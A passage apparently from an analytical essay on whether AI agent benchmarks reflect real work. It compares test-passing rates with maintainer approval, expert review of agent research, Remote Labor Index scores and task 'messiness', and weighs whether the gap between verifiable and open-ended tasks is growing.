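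For *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from large open-source projects. The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of attempts, but METR judged that none of its changes could be merged into the project as submitted. Even code that worked had problems such as missing tests, poor documentation or the wrong formatting. With only 18 tasks, the 38% is a rough figure, but the gap between it and zero is clear.

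METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) is larger and more careful. Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes written by agents. Maintainers differ in their standards, so they also reviewed 47 changes by people that their projects had really accepted. They approved only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each agent's approval rate by 68%, so that an agent with 34% approval would get an adjusted score of 50%:

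adjusted score = share of the agent's changes approved / share of human changes approved

After this correction, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the agents' changes that passed the tests. On average, the adjusted approval rate was about 24 percentage points below the automatic grader's score.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents. A human contributor usually gets comments from the maintainer and revises the work, while each agent had one attempt. The agents also date from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the rate for current models may be quite different. Still, if half of the passing changes are unacceptable, training with a reward based only on tests will strengthen many habits that a maintainer would object to, and a higher benchmark score will not show whether those habits improved.

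Rebuilding tasks may be less like everyday programming than bug fixes are. METR had hoped MirrorCode would supply longer tasks for its own tests, but one of its researchers later wrote that the tasks were less representative than those METR already had, and that models had partly mastered them before development was finished. Another contributor to the discussion pointed out that most jobs that take a person more than 16 hours are not fully self-contained. A designer who requires long tasks to fit entirely in one sandbox is therefore choosing from an unusual part of real work.

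### Unpublished research and paid projects

A scientist who has worked on a research question can judge someone else's answer to it, as a software maintainer judges a contribution. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions with unpublished answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the scientists who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

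This fits the difference between CORE-Bench, where agents can rerun nearly every study, and Epoch AI's experiment with a withheld method, where they achieved little of the gain that humans had. In each case the agents could do the technical work of research, and the problem was what they used that ability for. Two rejections are very weak evidence about how often experts would accept such results, though. If the two projects were a random sample, they would be compatible with an acceptance rate as high as three-quarters. Leading machine learning conferences also reject most of the papers that people submit, so a rejection alone does not show that an agent is worse than an ordinary researcher.

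The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) draws far more cases from paid freelance work, with 240 completed projects in fields such as architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours, and the mean was 28.9 hours because some took much longer. The agent gets the client's brief and files. Human judges then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would find it at least as good.

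When the index appeared, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting, and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The best score thus rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months on work that no simple program can grade. This is the best evidence against the idea that agents improve only where a computer can check the answer.

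The index still covers only part of a freelancer's job. Someone has already turned the client's wishes into a brief, and projects that need ongoing contact with the client are left out. The agent does not have to find the work, agree on a price, or respond to a client who wants something different after seeing the first draft. Readers also cannot tell from the score how the agents improved. A laboratory might have trained them on rebuilt software and simulated offices, on projects very similar to these, or on both.

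### Which work the benchmarks represent

A benchmark can also be judged by the kinds of work it covers. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) matched 72,342 tasks from 43 benchmarks to the 1,016 occupations in a US government classification. The tasks were heavily concentrated in programming, while most jobs and most pay are in other fields. An average score across popular benchmarks therefore mostly reflects performance on programming.

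OpenAI designed GDPval to avoid this by choosing 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy and asking experienced professionals to supply tasks. A small rise on GDPval after training, such as WorkForge's, is therefore more informative about office work than a large rise on a coding test. But covering the right occupations does not make the individual tasks realistic. In most GDPval tasks, whatever the occupation, the agent gets complete instructions and submits one finished document.

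In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR tried to measure what individual tasks lack by giving each task one point for every feature it had from a list of 16 that make work "messy". The features include limited resources, irreversible mistakes, surroundings that change during the work, a need to coordinate with others in real time, and no way to check the answer. METR's longer tasks averaged 3.2 points, and none scored more than 8. The researchers thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

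Agents did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones that took people equally long, but they had improved at about the same pace on both. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who trains agents on clean tasks. However, the result doesn't cover work that scores more than 8 points for messiness, and the models were those of early 2025.

The table compares the four families of constructed task on five features that matter in long projects. It describes typical examples, and individual benchmarks vary.

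| Feature | Rebuilt software | Reproduced papers | Simulated businesses | Sandboxed workplaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear goals | partly: the agent has to discover the required behaviour, but the original settles any doubt | partly: the paper omits details, but states the result | no: the goal is a final balance, though the agent picks the strategy | rarely |
| Changing conditions | no | no | yes | rarely |
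| Other people | no | no | simulated | simulated |
| Irreversible acts | almost none | few, such as wasting limited computing time | yes, until the next run | some, such as sending a message |
| Late feedback | little | hours, for slow experiments | weeks or months of simulated time | little |

Simulated businesses keep the most features of real work, but the world the agent acts in is invented. Rebuilding a program keeps hardly any of these features, though the reference program is real and the finished copy could be useful to somebody. Designers seem to have to choose between a tidy task with real material and a messy one with artificial material. Combining task families in training might help, but an agent that practises each feature separately may still struggle when it faces a vague request, an impatient client and a mistake it cannot undo at the same time.

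Even the features marked "yes" are weaker in simulations than in real work. A simulated bankruptcy ends one run, and the next begins with a full bank account. Delayed feedback also involves less waiting, because an agent can go through a simulated year in a few days, while a café owner who wants to know whether winter opening hours will be profitable has to wait for winter.

### Whether the gap is growing

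In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. They argue that progress on tasks with checkable answers is a poor basis for predicting what will happen elsewhere, and that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability.

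Several of the comparisons support them, as does METR's disappointing experience with model-designed evaluations. Neither of Kirgis and colleagues' research results satisfied experts. In METR's study of maintainers, adjusted approval rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, although METR is less confident in this trend than in the gap between the two.

Scores on the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index support the opposite reading, because they should have barely changed if agents had improved only at tasks a program can check. Petersson draws a similar lesson from vending machines. Agents could hardly run them at first, ran them tolerably about six months later, and then found them so easy that Andon Labs moved on to a café. On this view, agents are failing at the café and the online businesses now much as they failed at vending machines in early 2025,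 and the losses are a poor guide to what agents will be able to do in a year.

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "open-ended", which has two meanings. Work can be open-ended because no program can be used to judge its quality, as with a logo or an animation, or because nobody has specified what to make, as with choosing a research question or a business. The Remote Labor Index shows rapid progress on the first type. The evidence on the second comes from two research projects and a few days of trading, which is far too little to establish a trend.

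Both sides can also be right about the same numbers. Suppose an agent's score on tests rises from 40% to 80% over two years, while the share of its work that a maintainer would accept rises from 20% to 45%. The gap has grown from 20 points to 35, and the share of acceptable work has more than doubled. Someone deciding whether to use the agent will care about the 45% rather than the gap, which matters for deciding whether to trust the benchmark.

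Neither trend shows how much of the progress came from constructed environments. One small clue comes from simulated vending, where Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse than its predecessor. Petersson links this drop to Anthropic's statement that it had removed a part of training meant to develop business skills. If he is right, the model's general ability and practice at programming did not make up for the lost business training. But Anthropic also made other changes between the two models, so only a comparison that removed the business training alone could confirm his explanation.
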